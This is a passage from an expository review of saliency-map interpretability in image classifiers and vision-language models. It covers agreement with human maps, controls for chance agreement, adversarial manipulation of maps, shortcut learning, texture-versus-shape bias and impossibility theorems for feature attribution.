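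Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain activity that other researchers had recorded while eight people looked at photographs. The choice of encoder mattered most for these predictions, and the choice of decoder made no clear difference on average. The eight people kept their eyes on the centre of each image and judged whether they had seen it before, so both the measurement and the task differed from those in the gaze experiment. Still, the part of a model that seemed to make it more humanlike depended on what the researchers had measured in humans.

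This comparison isn't fully controlled either. The LSTM and transformer decoders differed in size, depth and how they compute attention. The maps also show attention weights, which may not reflect what the captions depend on. Christian and colleagues suggest another reason why flat maps may do well. A model takes in the whole grid at once, but people have to explore a photograph to find out what is in it, and a map that covers everything can match some of that exploration.

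### Heatmaps against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and support devices like pacemakers. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and clicked on the most representative point of each. The researchers scored both the heatmaps and the second group's annotations against the first group's outlines. The second group's scores showed how closely experts agree and served as a human baseline for the heatmaps.

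The researchers tested seven saliency methods on three convolutional networks. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists. They used only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, to avoid penalising the heatmap for the network's errors. The radiologists in the baseline group also knew which findings were present.

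On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' in the preprint and 24% lower in the published version, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. The researchers also calculated a hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's hottest point, or the point a radiologist clicked, lay inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' in the preprint.

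The gap varied widely between findings. In the preprint, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. It seems unlikely that the network located consolidation better than three experts. Radiologists differ in how they draw the edges of a finding, and a broad heatmap may happen to fit one group's outlines better than another group's do. Even for enlarged hearts, where the experts' overlap was highest, it averaged only 0.720. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for four of the findings, so they often agreed on where something was even when they drew its edges differently.

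IoU and hit rate can give conflicting results for the same heatmap. In one X-ray with fluid around a lung, the map's IoU with the reference outline was only 0.078, but its hottest point was inside that outline. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Hit rate doesn't measure how far the heat spreads, so it can't show whether a map also covers healthy tissue. *MedicalPatchNet*, a more recent chest X-ray classifier, was evaluated with the same hit-rate test and expert outlines.

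Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps did worst on small, long or irregular findings. They think one reason may be the coarseness of Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 map. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the map spans roughly 143 pixels in each direction. If so, part of the gap comes from the map's resolution, which doesn't depend on how the network reached its answer. They also found that overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.285.

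Other medical studies show why a baseline matters. The lung cancer study reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports 0.08, but calls the match between its heatmaps and known signs of disease "compelling evidence" that the model learned legitimate patterns. An IoU of 0.08 could come from a map that covers a whole lesion and a surrounding area more than 11 times as large, or from one that mostly misses the lesion. The images and models differ, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show which network is more reliable. But without a comparison with experts or with randomly placed maps, it is hard to see how such a low overlap could be compelling evidence.

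Even with a human baseline, the cause of a poor match can remain unclear. The network in Saporta and colleagues' study detected support devices very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of X-rays with and without them. Yet the hottest point of its map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have relied on something other than the device, the map may have been wrong, or both. Saporta and colleagues worry most that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a bad map, and the radiologists' outlines alone can't rule that out.

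## What agreement with people is evidence of

A good match between a saliency map and a human reference map, like a poor one, can have several causes. Treating a good match as a sign of understanding requires two inferences. The first is that the model depends on the regions the map marks, which are the ones people consider important. The second is that the model therefore relies on the properties that make the label correct. The first inference fails if the map is unfaithful. The second fails if a shortcut lies in the same region. For example, a model could identify a freight car by the graffiti on its side.

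Agreement with people is still probabilistic evidence of understanding if sound models match people more often than models that use shortcuts do. A larger difference makes the evidence stronger.

Suppose half the models in a collection are sound and half use shortcuts. The sound models' maps match people 90% of the time, and the others' maps match 70% of the time. After one match, the probability that a model is sound is:

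(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The match raises the probability from 50% to about 56%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the 90% match rate to the rate for shortcut-using models. If those models matched only 10% of the time, the same match would raise the probability to 90%. In the original example, a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match because it lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

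More images would help if each gave independent evidence. Ten matches in a row would then raise the probability to about 92%. But a model that relies on graffiti could match people on every painted wagon, so the tenth match would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

Unfaithful maps weaken the evidence further. Suppose half the maps are unfaithful and match people 80% of the time whatever the model relies on. The overall match rates become 85% for sound models and 75% for the others, and a match now raises the probability that a model is sound only to 53%.

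All these rates are invented. To measure real ones, researchers would need many models whose reliance on shortcuts they already knew, for example because they had planted the shortcuts themselves.

### What raises agreement without understanding

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the frame, so people mark the middle as important. Any method that favours the centre will match their marks. Large objects have a similar effect, because even a badly placed map will overlap with an object that fills most of the picture.

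Blurring a saliency map can also raise its agreement with people, as it did for the captioning models' attention maps. Reference maps that combine several people's responses are usually smooth, so a smooth saliency map tends to match them better than a speckled one, even if both come from the same computation.

Choosing the best-looking map can remove most of the remaining evidence. Suppose an author makes three maps for each image and publishes the one that looks best. If each map of an unsound model independently has a 70% chance of matching people, at least one of the three will match 97.3% of the time. For a sound model with a 90% chance per map, the figure is 99.9%. A published match then raises a 50% prior probability that the model is sound to only about 51%. Real maps of one image are not independent, but Grad-CAM on a vision transformer allows far more than three.

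### Controls for chance agreement

Four controls can show how much agreement these causes produce.

| Control | How to run it | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-only map | Score one fixed central blob, or people's average map, against every human reference map | Agreement due to centred photographs |
| Another image's map | Score the model's map for one photograph against the human map for a different one | Agreement due to large objects, blur or anything else that isn't specific to the photograph |
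| Untrained model | Apply the same method to a network with random weights | Agreement due to the method, the architecture or the image's own edges and textures |
| Agreement between people | Score one group's maps against another group's | How high a score is reasonable to expect |

An author who chose among many settings should run the same search on the controls. If the best of 100 maps from an untrained network also matches people well, the search explains much of the agreement.

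In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) show why the untrained control matters. They summed all the feature maps in a network's last layer, kept the positions above the average, and compared the resulting box with one drawn around the object. They counted an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5 as a success. The table gives success rates on ImageNet and on a collection of bird photographs.

| Source of the box | ImageNet | Birds |
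|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Trained ViT-Base | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Untrained ViT-Base | 40.5% | 31.9% |
| The whole photograph | 38.8% | 19.1% |

Training barely improved how well the ResNet found objects by this method. Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so more of the network's units output zero there, even with random weights. A box around the whole photograph succeeded on 38.8% of ImageNet images because the objects in them were so large.

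They conclude that the effect occurs in convolutional networks but not in transformers. The ImageNet results support this conclusion, since the untrained transformer did only slightly better than the whole photograph. But on birds it did better by almost 13 percentage points, so transformers can also reach some agreement with people without training.

The method in the table ignores the class score. When Cao and Wu used CAM, which depends on the classifier's weights, the ResNet's success rate on ImageNet was 52.9% with training and 33.8% without. Researchers therefore need to run this control for each method separately. The control checks whether the map lands on the object without training, whereas a randomisation test checks whether the map changes when the weights become random. A map can change a great deal and still land on the object.

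### Human maps from an online game

The largest comparisons between models and people use maps from ClickMe, an online game. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, showed players an ImageNet photograph with its label and asked them to paint over the parts most useful for recognising the object. The game fed only the painted parts to a neural network, and the round ended when the network classified the object correctly or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points. In total, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. Players mostly painted animals' faces and, for vehicles, favoured parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

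Players might have learned to paint whatever helped the network instead of what helps people. Linsley and colleagues argue against this, citing a strong correlation between the maps and those from an earlier version of the game, in which a person did the guessing.

They also tested whether the painted parts were enough for people to recognise objects. They gave 120 new participants just over half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph contained an animal. One group saw the regions that ClickMe players had painted, and the other saw regions from Salicon, which maps where people point a mouse while viewing pictures without a task. The first group reached its best accuracy when only 6% of the pixels were visible, while the second needed the full image.

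ClickMe is a better reference than gaze for studying recognition because the test hid parts of the image and measured people's answers. But the test used only 80 photographs and one easy question. A face may be enough to identify something as an animal but not to tell two breeds of dog apart.

### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used these maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* to compare 84 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with people. They used plain gradient maps for every network, so differences in saliency method could not explain the results. They measured agreement by rank correlation and divided it by a human baseline of 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players.

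Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to DenseNet-121, which reached 38% of the human baseline, and fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, labelled 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but reached only 22% of the baseline. That was the same agreement score as BagNet-33, which was right 63% of the time.

For the centre control, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and scored it against the map for each photograph. The gradient maps of 42 of the 84 networks matched people no better than this single map did.

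Agreement may have declined because accurate networks increasingly rely on shortcuts in ImageNet. Fel and colleagues consider this as likely as the networks having surpassed people. Gradient maps may also be noisier or less faithful in newer designs, which would lower agreement even if the networks relied on the same features as before.

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use saliency maps of the networks. They took 200 photographs, revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked as important, and put noise everywhere else. They then compared how quickly 199 people and the networks became accurate at detecting animals as more pixels appeared. The most accurate networks again resembled people less than the others did. This is better evidence of a real difference in how people and these networks process images, although the noise itself may have made some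 networks less accurate.

### Newer models

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it, agreed most with ClickMe. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human maps. Agreement fell sharply among more accurate networks, and neither their architecture nor the amount of training data explained the differences between them.

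The peak at this network may partly reflect the choice of map. A gradient measures how much a network's output changes when pixels change slightly, and the output of robust networks changes less. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found a link between robustness and human-like explanations in networks with a strict limit on how fast their output can change. Training for robustness could therefore make a gradient map look more human without changing which features the network uses to the same extent.

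Linsley, Feng and Serre also compared the networks' internal activity with recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. These comparisons didn't use saliency maps, but they showed a similar rise and fall. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people on one version of ImageNet, predicted the recordings only about as well as a small network from 2019. This makes it less likely that the decline comes entirely from bad gradient maps.

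They conclude that the newer networks use different visual strategies from people, such as relying on background textures. The neural recordings support the claim that the strategies differ, but they can't show that the networks' strategies are shortcuts. A network might identify a bird by the pattern on its wing while people mark its face, and both would be relying on the bird. If models that are accurate and sound often differ from people in this way, the 90% match rate in the invented example is too high, and a mismatch is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it was in that example.

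*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the ClickMe comparison to models whose training lies between classifying images and learning to generate them. These models classify a compressed version of each image. The researchers measured sensitivity to that version to keep the compression network from dominating the map. This adjustment is reasonable, but it means the scores may not be directly comparable with those from ordinary gradient maps.

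### Training a model to match people

If sound models tend to match people, training models to match people might make them sound. ClickMe's designers tried this by adding an attention module to a ResNet-50 and penalising differences between the module's activity and the human maps during training. The error rate on new images fell from 53.9% to 49.3%, and agreement with the human maps rose from 64% to 89% of the similarity between players. The same network did worse when they trained it with simple boxes around objects instead, so the detail in the human maps seems to have helped.

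Fel and colleagues developed a more general method, which they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification error + λ Σᵢ ‖[z(Gᵢ)]⁺ − [z(Hᵢ)]⁺‖ + penalty on large weights

Gᵢ is the network's gradient map and Hᵢ is the human map, both reduced to the i-th level of coarseness. The function z rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. λ sets how much matching people matters. The network therefore has to match the areas people marked most, at several scales, while still learning the labels.

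Adding the human maps to a ViT's training raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human baseline and its accuracy by 4%. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the maps reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet-50. They did not check this for the ViT, so part of its gain might come from the recipe.

After such training, agreement with people is much weaker evidence of understanding, because the training can raise the match rate of both sound models and models that use shortcuts. If both kinds match people 95% of the time, a match doesn't change the probability that a model is sound, so a prior of 50% stays at 50%. The network may still have become sounder, but establishing that requires a different test.

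### Changing the map but not the model's reliance

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, demonstrated how far a map can change while the answers stay much the same. They took three trained convolutional networks and continued training them with a penalty on their saliency maps. In one version, the penalty was the squared difference between the network's map and a fixed pattern, such as a bright frame around the edge of the picture:

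penalty = average of ‖map − chosen pattern‖²

With a human map as the chosen pattern, this would be very similar to the harmonizer's penalty.

When Heo and colleagues targeted Grad-CAM, the networks learned to move the heat to the frame for 82% to 97% of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. In another version, a ResNet-50 learned to swap its Grad-CAM maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in most pictures that contained both. Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, or about 1.6 on average.

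Heo and colleagues tested whether the networks had started to rely on different regions. They altered pixels in order of importance and recorded how the prediction changed, using a DenseNet-121 they had trained to remove heat from the regions that were originally hottest in its map. Altering pixels in the order given by the original network's map affected both networks almost equally. Altering them in the order given by the manipulated network's own map had less effect on that network than altering them in random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same regions as before, although its map now highlighted others.

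Grad-CAM passed the original randomisation tests because its maps depend on the network's weights. Heo and colleagues used that dependence by changing the weights in ways that altered the maps far more than the predictions.

A second saliency method can sometimes reveal such a manipulation. Networks trained to change their Grad-CAM maps often kept fairly normal relevance propagation maps. Grad-CAM was a less reliable check on relevance propagation, because training a network to change its relevance propagation maps often changed its Grad-CAM maps too. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. Making it produce a convincing false map lowered the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points.

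Heo and colleagues set out to deceive, which ordinary researchers do not. But training a network to match human maps can also produce misleading maps. The network can lower the penalty by relying on different features or by changing its gradients while relying on the same ones, and both can lower it equally.

### Rewarding heat in the right place

The reward that Gong and colleagues used in *Saliency-R1* works less directly. Their model writes several answers to each question. Each answer earns points for being correct, for following the required format, and for the share of its heat inside the marked box. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Unlike the method of Heo and colleagues, it does not calculate how to adjust the map itself, so it may be less likely to change only the map.

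A map with all its heat in one corner of the box would still earn the full reward, even if the question required the model to compare two things inside the box. The maps also measure only the direct contribution of each image token to the words of the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be more faithful, but they chose this one because it adds almost no computation.

The maps were tested by deletion and insertion on a small base model, before any training on the map reward. Removing the hottest 5% of pixels from captioned photographs lowered the model's normalised score to 71, compared with 76 for AttnLRP, the next best method. This is good evidence that the maps were reasonably faithful at the start, but not that they stayed faithful once training rewarded the model for putting heat in the box.

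One of their experiments suggests that the training changed more than the map. They trained a version on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was only 0.6% below that of the full version, which would put it above the version trained without the map reward. If training had changed only the map, accuracy would probably not have improved. But the benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, which a model can get better at while still using shortcuts.

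### How to tell whether the training helped

Defenders of training on human maps can reply that the aim is a better model, so it doesn't matter if agreement is no longer good evidence. Some results support them. After training on ClickMe maps, Fel and colleagues' ViT also became more like people in the experiment with partly hidden animals, although its training didn't require this. Linsley, Feng and Serre add that such networks predict the activity of monkey neurons better and respond more like people to adversarial changes. These measures don't use the map that the training targeted, so a change in the map alone can't easily explain the results.

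They measure similarity to people, but a direct test of soundness needs images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They combined chest X-rays from two collections and trained networks to detect enlarged hearts. In the training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the first collection, so a network could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. In the test images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the second collection. A similar dataset linked pneumonia to the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

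They used masks of the relevant region in several ways. "Masked" training scrambled everything outside the region. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal features for the full and scrambled images. GradMask penalised gradients outside the region. The first number in the table measures how well the networks separated sick from healthy patients in the test images. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 means the network mostly followed the shortcut. The second number is the overlap (IoU) between the gradient map and the mask.

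| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70, overlap 0.40 | 0.20, overlap 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77, overlap 0.38 | 0.56, overlap 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, overlap 0.62 | 0.68, overlap 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74, overlap 0.57 | 0.49, overlap 0.17 |

Training with masks reduced reliance on the shortcut. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the score from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell slightly, so anyone judging by the maps would have concluded that the training had failed. GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, but its network did no better than guessing. The network had mostly stopped following the shortcut but had not learned to recognise the disease.

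Better maps went with better performance in an artificial dataset, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in the X-rays. They suggest that a network may learn features inside the mask that also occur outside it, and a shortcut can lie inside the mask too. They used small datasets, one convolutional design and an extreme reversal of the shortcut, so the relationship could be stronger elsewhere. Training with masks could also hurt performance. When the collection gave no clue to the diagnosis, ActDiff lowered the score for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

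A similar test could settle whether the harmonizer or *Saliency-R1* improves what models rely on. Researchers would train one copy of a model on labels alone, one with the correct human maps, and one with human maps from the wrong photographs. The third copy would show whether any extra penalty on the map has the same effect. They would then test all three on images that lack the shortcut or reverse it, and run deletion tests on the trained copies. If the copy with the correct maps does best on those images, the training improved what the model relies on, whether or not its saliency maps look more human. If that copy differs from the others only in its maps, the training improved only the maps.

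## Whether knowing where a model looks tells what it has recognised

A faithful saliency map can show that a model's score depends on an animal in a photograph, but not whether the model used the animal's outline, fur or colour. To find out what the model recognised, researchers need other evidence, such as how it labels images in which two properties of the same region suggest different labels.

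### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to redraw one picture with the textures of another. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

For an image of a cat with elephant skin, a faithful saliency map for "elephant" would highlight the animal's body because the skin is there, and one for "cat" would highlight much the same area because the outline is there. Someone who saw only the highlighted area could not tell whether the skin or the outline had produced the model's answer.

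The full set contained 1,280 images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on either texture or shape. The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its top five guesses included the correct label 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

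Newer models' answers match the shape more often. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for ViT-22B. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues asked vision-language models which of 16 options best described each image.

| Who or what answered | Share of shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
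| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on painting-style images | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | About 60% |
| Vision-language models tested in 2024 | 52.9% to 73.8% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |

Gavrikov and colleagues also lowered the share of shape answers to 49%, and raised it to 72%, by changing the wording of the question. In many vision-language models, the part that processes the image never receives the question. A saliency map computed from that part alone would be the same for both wordings, even if one led the model to answer by texture and the other by shape.

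### Doubts about the shape scores

The percentages are less certain than the distinction between location and content. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object, so the images contain more evidence for the texture label. The texture can also bring colours and pieces of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

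*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. Removing background texture raised models' shape scores, although the models and the objects' shapes stayed the same.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score depends only on the ratio of shape to texture identifications. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Many of the original images are also hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%.

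Kim and colleagues built a new test with clear images of shape and texture, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They measured how highly each model ranked the correct label. The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 transformers they tested preferred shape. However, the shape and texture categories contain different objects, so a model could appear to prefer shape because it is better at recognising hourglasses than strawberries.

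*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that most of the recent transformers it tested contain enough information about shape to separate an object from its background. For several of them, randomising the textures made no difference. These findings do not show that the models use this information to choose a label.

The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that newer models rely more on shape than older ones, but not a precise estimate of how much any of them does. A saliency map alone would not settle the dispute, because a model that highlights an object could be responding to either its shape or its texture.

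### Other properties that share a location

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the method to seven other conflicts and tested recent vision-language models. One conflict combined the coarse light and dark areas of one object with the fine detail of a second. Another used the red, green and blue channels to show three different objects. A third had the name of one object printed over a picture of a different one. The researchers also collected ten human answers for each image.

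| Share of answers that matched | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coarse pattern, not the fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| The object in the green channel, out of three | 71.2% | 57.8% | 55.3% | 47.1% |
| The pictured object, not the printed word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |

People and Gemma-4-12B could look at the same part of a coarse-and-fine image and still usually name different objects. Comparing where they look would not reveal this difference.

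Prompting changed some preferences much more than others. When the prompt told Gemma-4-12B to use the printed word, the share of its answers that matched the word rose from 6.6% to 98.7%. When the prompt told it to use the coarse pattern, the share that matched the pattern rose only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the prompt-resistant properties were hard to extract from the models' visual tokens with simple classifiers, so little of that information may have reached the part of the model that follows instructions.

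### The source tag in the horse photographs

The strongest argument for saliency maps comes from a case where a model's shortcut was in a separate part of the image from the object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to show that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a line of text naming the photograph's source. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs could not have revealed this, because the text would have helped the classifier there too.

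The title refers to a real horse named Hans. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how Hans appeared to understand human language but was responding to subtle facial expressions. He stopped answering correctly when he could not see the questioner's face.

The heatmap was useful because the tag was a line of text and visibly not part of the horse, so a viewer could find heat on it suspicious without knowing how the classifier worked. The viewer could then easily check by cropping the tag out of a horse photograph, or pasting it into a photograph of something else, and seeing whether the label changed.

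This is a stronger example than one where a map confirms what a researcher expected, because the map revealed an unexpected fault. But a single success cannot show how often maps miss such faults, and shortcuts that nobody noticed are not reported as failures of saliency maps.

### Shortcuts inside the object

A shortcut inside the object, such as graffiti on a freight car, is harder to notice because the map highlights the area the viewer expects. Some shortcuts are not confined to a small region of the image. The table assumes that the map is faithful.

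| Shortcut | Where the heat falls | What a viewer is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A source tag in the corner | On the tag | The classifier is using something other than the horse |
| Graffiti on a freight car | On the side of the car | The classifier has found the freight car |
| Staining colour on a tissue slide | On the tissue | The classifier is examining the tissue |
| Blur in the background | Across the background | The background matters, for unknown reasons |

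In the middle two cases, a more accurate map would not help much. The viewer would still have to guess which property of the region mattered, and would naturally guess the one that makes the label correct. For the blurred background, the map would suggest a problem without explaining it, since the model could be relying on the scene, its colours or the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues used networks with planted shortcuts to test whether three kinds of method can detect a shortcut the user does not know about in advance. The methods were saliency maps, methods that relate an answer to human concepts, and methods that rank the training images by their influence on an answer. They found all three kinds ineffective.

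A user who already suspects that a model relies on a tag in the image can compare maps of images with and without the tag. Without that suspicion, the user has to notice something odd in an ordinary set of maps, and may also have to ignore the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in normal networks. Many demonstrations of saliency maps involve the first, easier task, because the researcher planted the shortcut or already knew about it.

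*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. The two conclusions may be compatible, because an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut that a statistical comparison detects but a person looking at a few images does not. Researchers therefore have to test users as well as maps to show that the maps help them.

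### Whether maps help people predict a model

Researchers can test users by asking them to predict the model's answers to new images. If people can learn from a map what the model has recognised, they should predict better after seeing its earlier answers with maps than after seeing the answers alone.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 participants to measure how useful saliency methods were in three realistic scenarios. How much each method helped people understand the AI system varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues conclude that people need qualitatively different information about models, and that improving the scores of existing methods is not enough.

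This result counts against any general claim that maps do or do not help people. One plausible reason for the variation is that a map shows where a model looks but not what it recognises there. A map should help when the model's right and wrong answers depend on different places, such as an animal and the snow behind it. It should help much less when the model is choosing between two similar breeds, because the map may highlight the animal's head for both answers.

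Workers in the Mechanical Turk studies of Guided Grad-CAM did not predict a network's answers to new images, so the studies don't show whether the maps help people predict those answers.

Studies of whether people notice a model's errors also need to report separately how often participants accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and to include a comparison group that sees no maps. If a model is right on 90 of 100 images, a participant who accepts every answer will judge 90% of them correctly but catch none of the ten errors. If maps make the answers more convincing, participants could accept more of both the correct and the wrong ones.

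### What a score implies about changed images

People often read a high score as a prediction that changing the region would change the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some well-known methods cannot support such predictions in general. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
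- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

A model whose input is a single pixel shows the problem. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0, whatever the model outputs at other brightness values. Here are three invented models.

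| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Pixel's score | Effect of raising brightness to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises by 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output falls by 0.5 |

Model A has a high score for a pixel even though small changes from that pixel's present value don't affect the model's output. Models B and C both have a score of zero for a pixel that strongly affects their output. They respond to it in opposite directions, but the scores don't distinguish B from C.

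Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. They proved that for any score and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. A class is flexible enough if it includes certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The result also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

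They express the consequence as a test between two possible behaviours, such as "the output does not respond to this feature" and "it does". Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting the second, each taken for the worst-case model. A user who relies only on the method's scores cannot do better than:

specificity = 1 − sensitivity

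Guessing achieves the same. A coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always choosing the second behaviour gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond in two ways to the objection that training does not produce worst-case models. First, they show that even for a family of very simple curves, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models on average, under one choice of baseline. Second, they tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. The tasks were to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

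On the three image datasets, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs for altered inputs. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks may have learned simpler rules.

The image experiment was a severe test because it treated each pixel as a separate feature and used changes of up to 10% of its range. Someone who reads a heatmap usually wants to know about a whole region, such as a wheel or a patch of graffiti, so the near-chance results are weak evidence about maps made of large patches. The theorem applies more widely, since Bilodeau and colleagues extended it to groups of features.

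The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM is not complete in the sense the theorem requires: it discards negative values, and its scores need not add up to the difference from a baseline. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM either. Its absence from both is not evidence that it supports predictions about changed images, and anyone who wants to use it that way has to establish its reliability by experiment.

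Plain gradients also fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these gradients correctly identify whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. But covering the graffiti on a freight car is a large change, so this guarantee does not help much with the questions people usually use heatmaps to answer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which is that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This could help when a model recognises a bicycle from either wheel, because a group can contain both wheels. But a group still only identifies pixels, so it doesn't show whether their shape or colour mattered.

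Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on changed inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect whether a 5% change in pixel values moves the output by more than 1%. The test would never give a false positive and would detect real sensitivity over 90% of the time, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. An experimenter with a specific hypothesis, such as "the model needs the watermark", could start with far fewer runs.

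### Changing one property at a time

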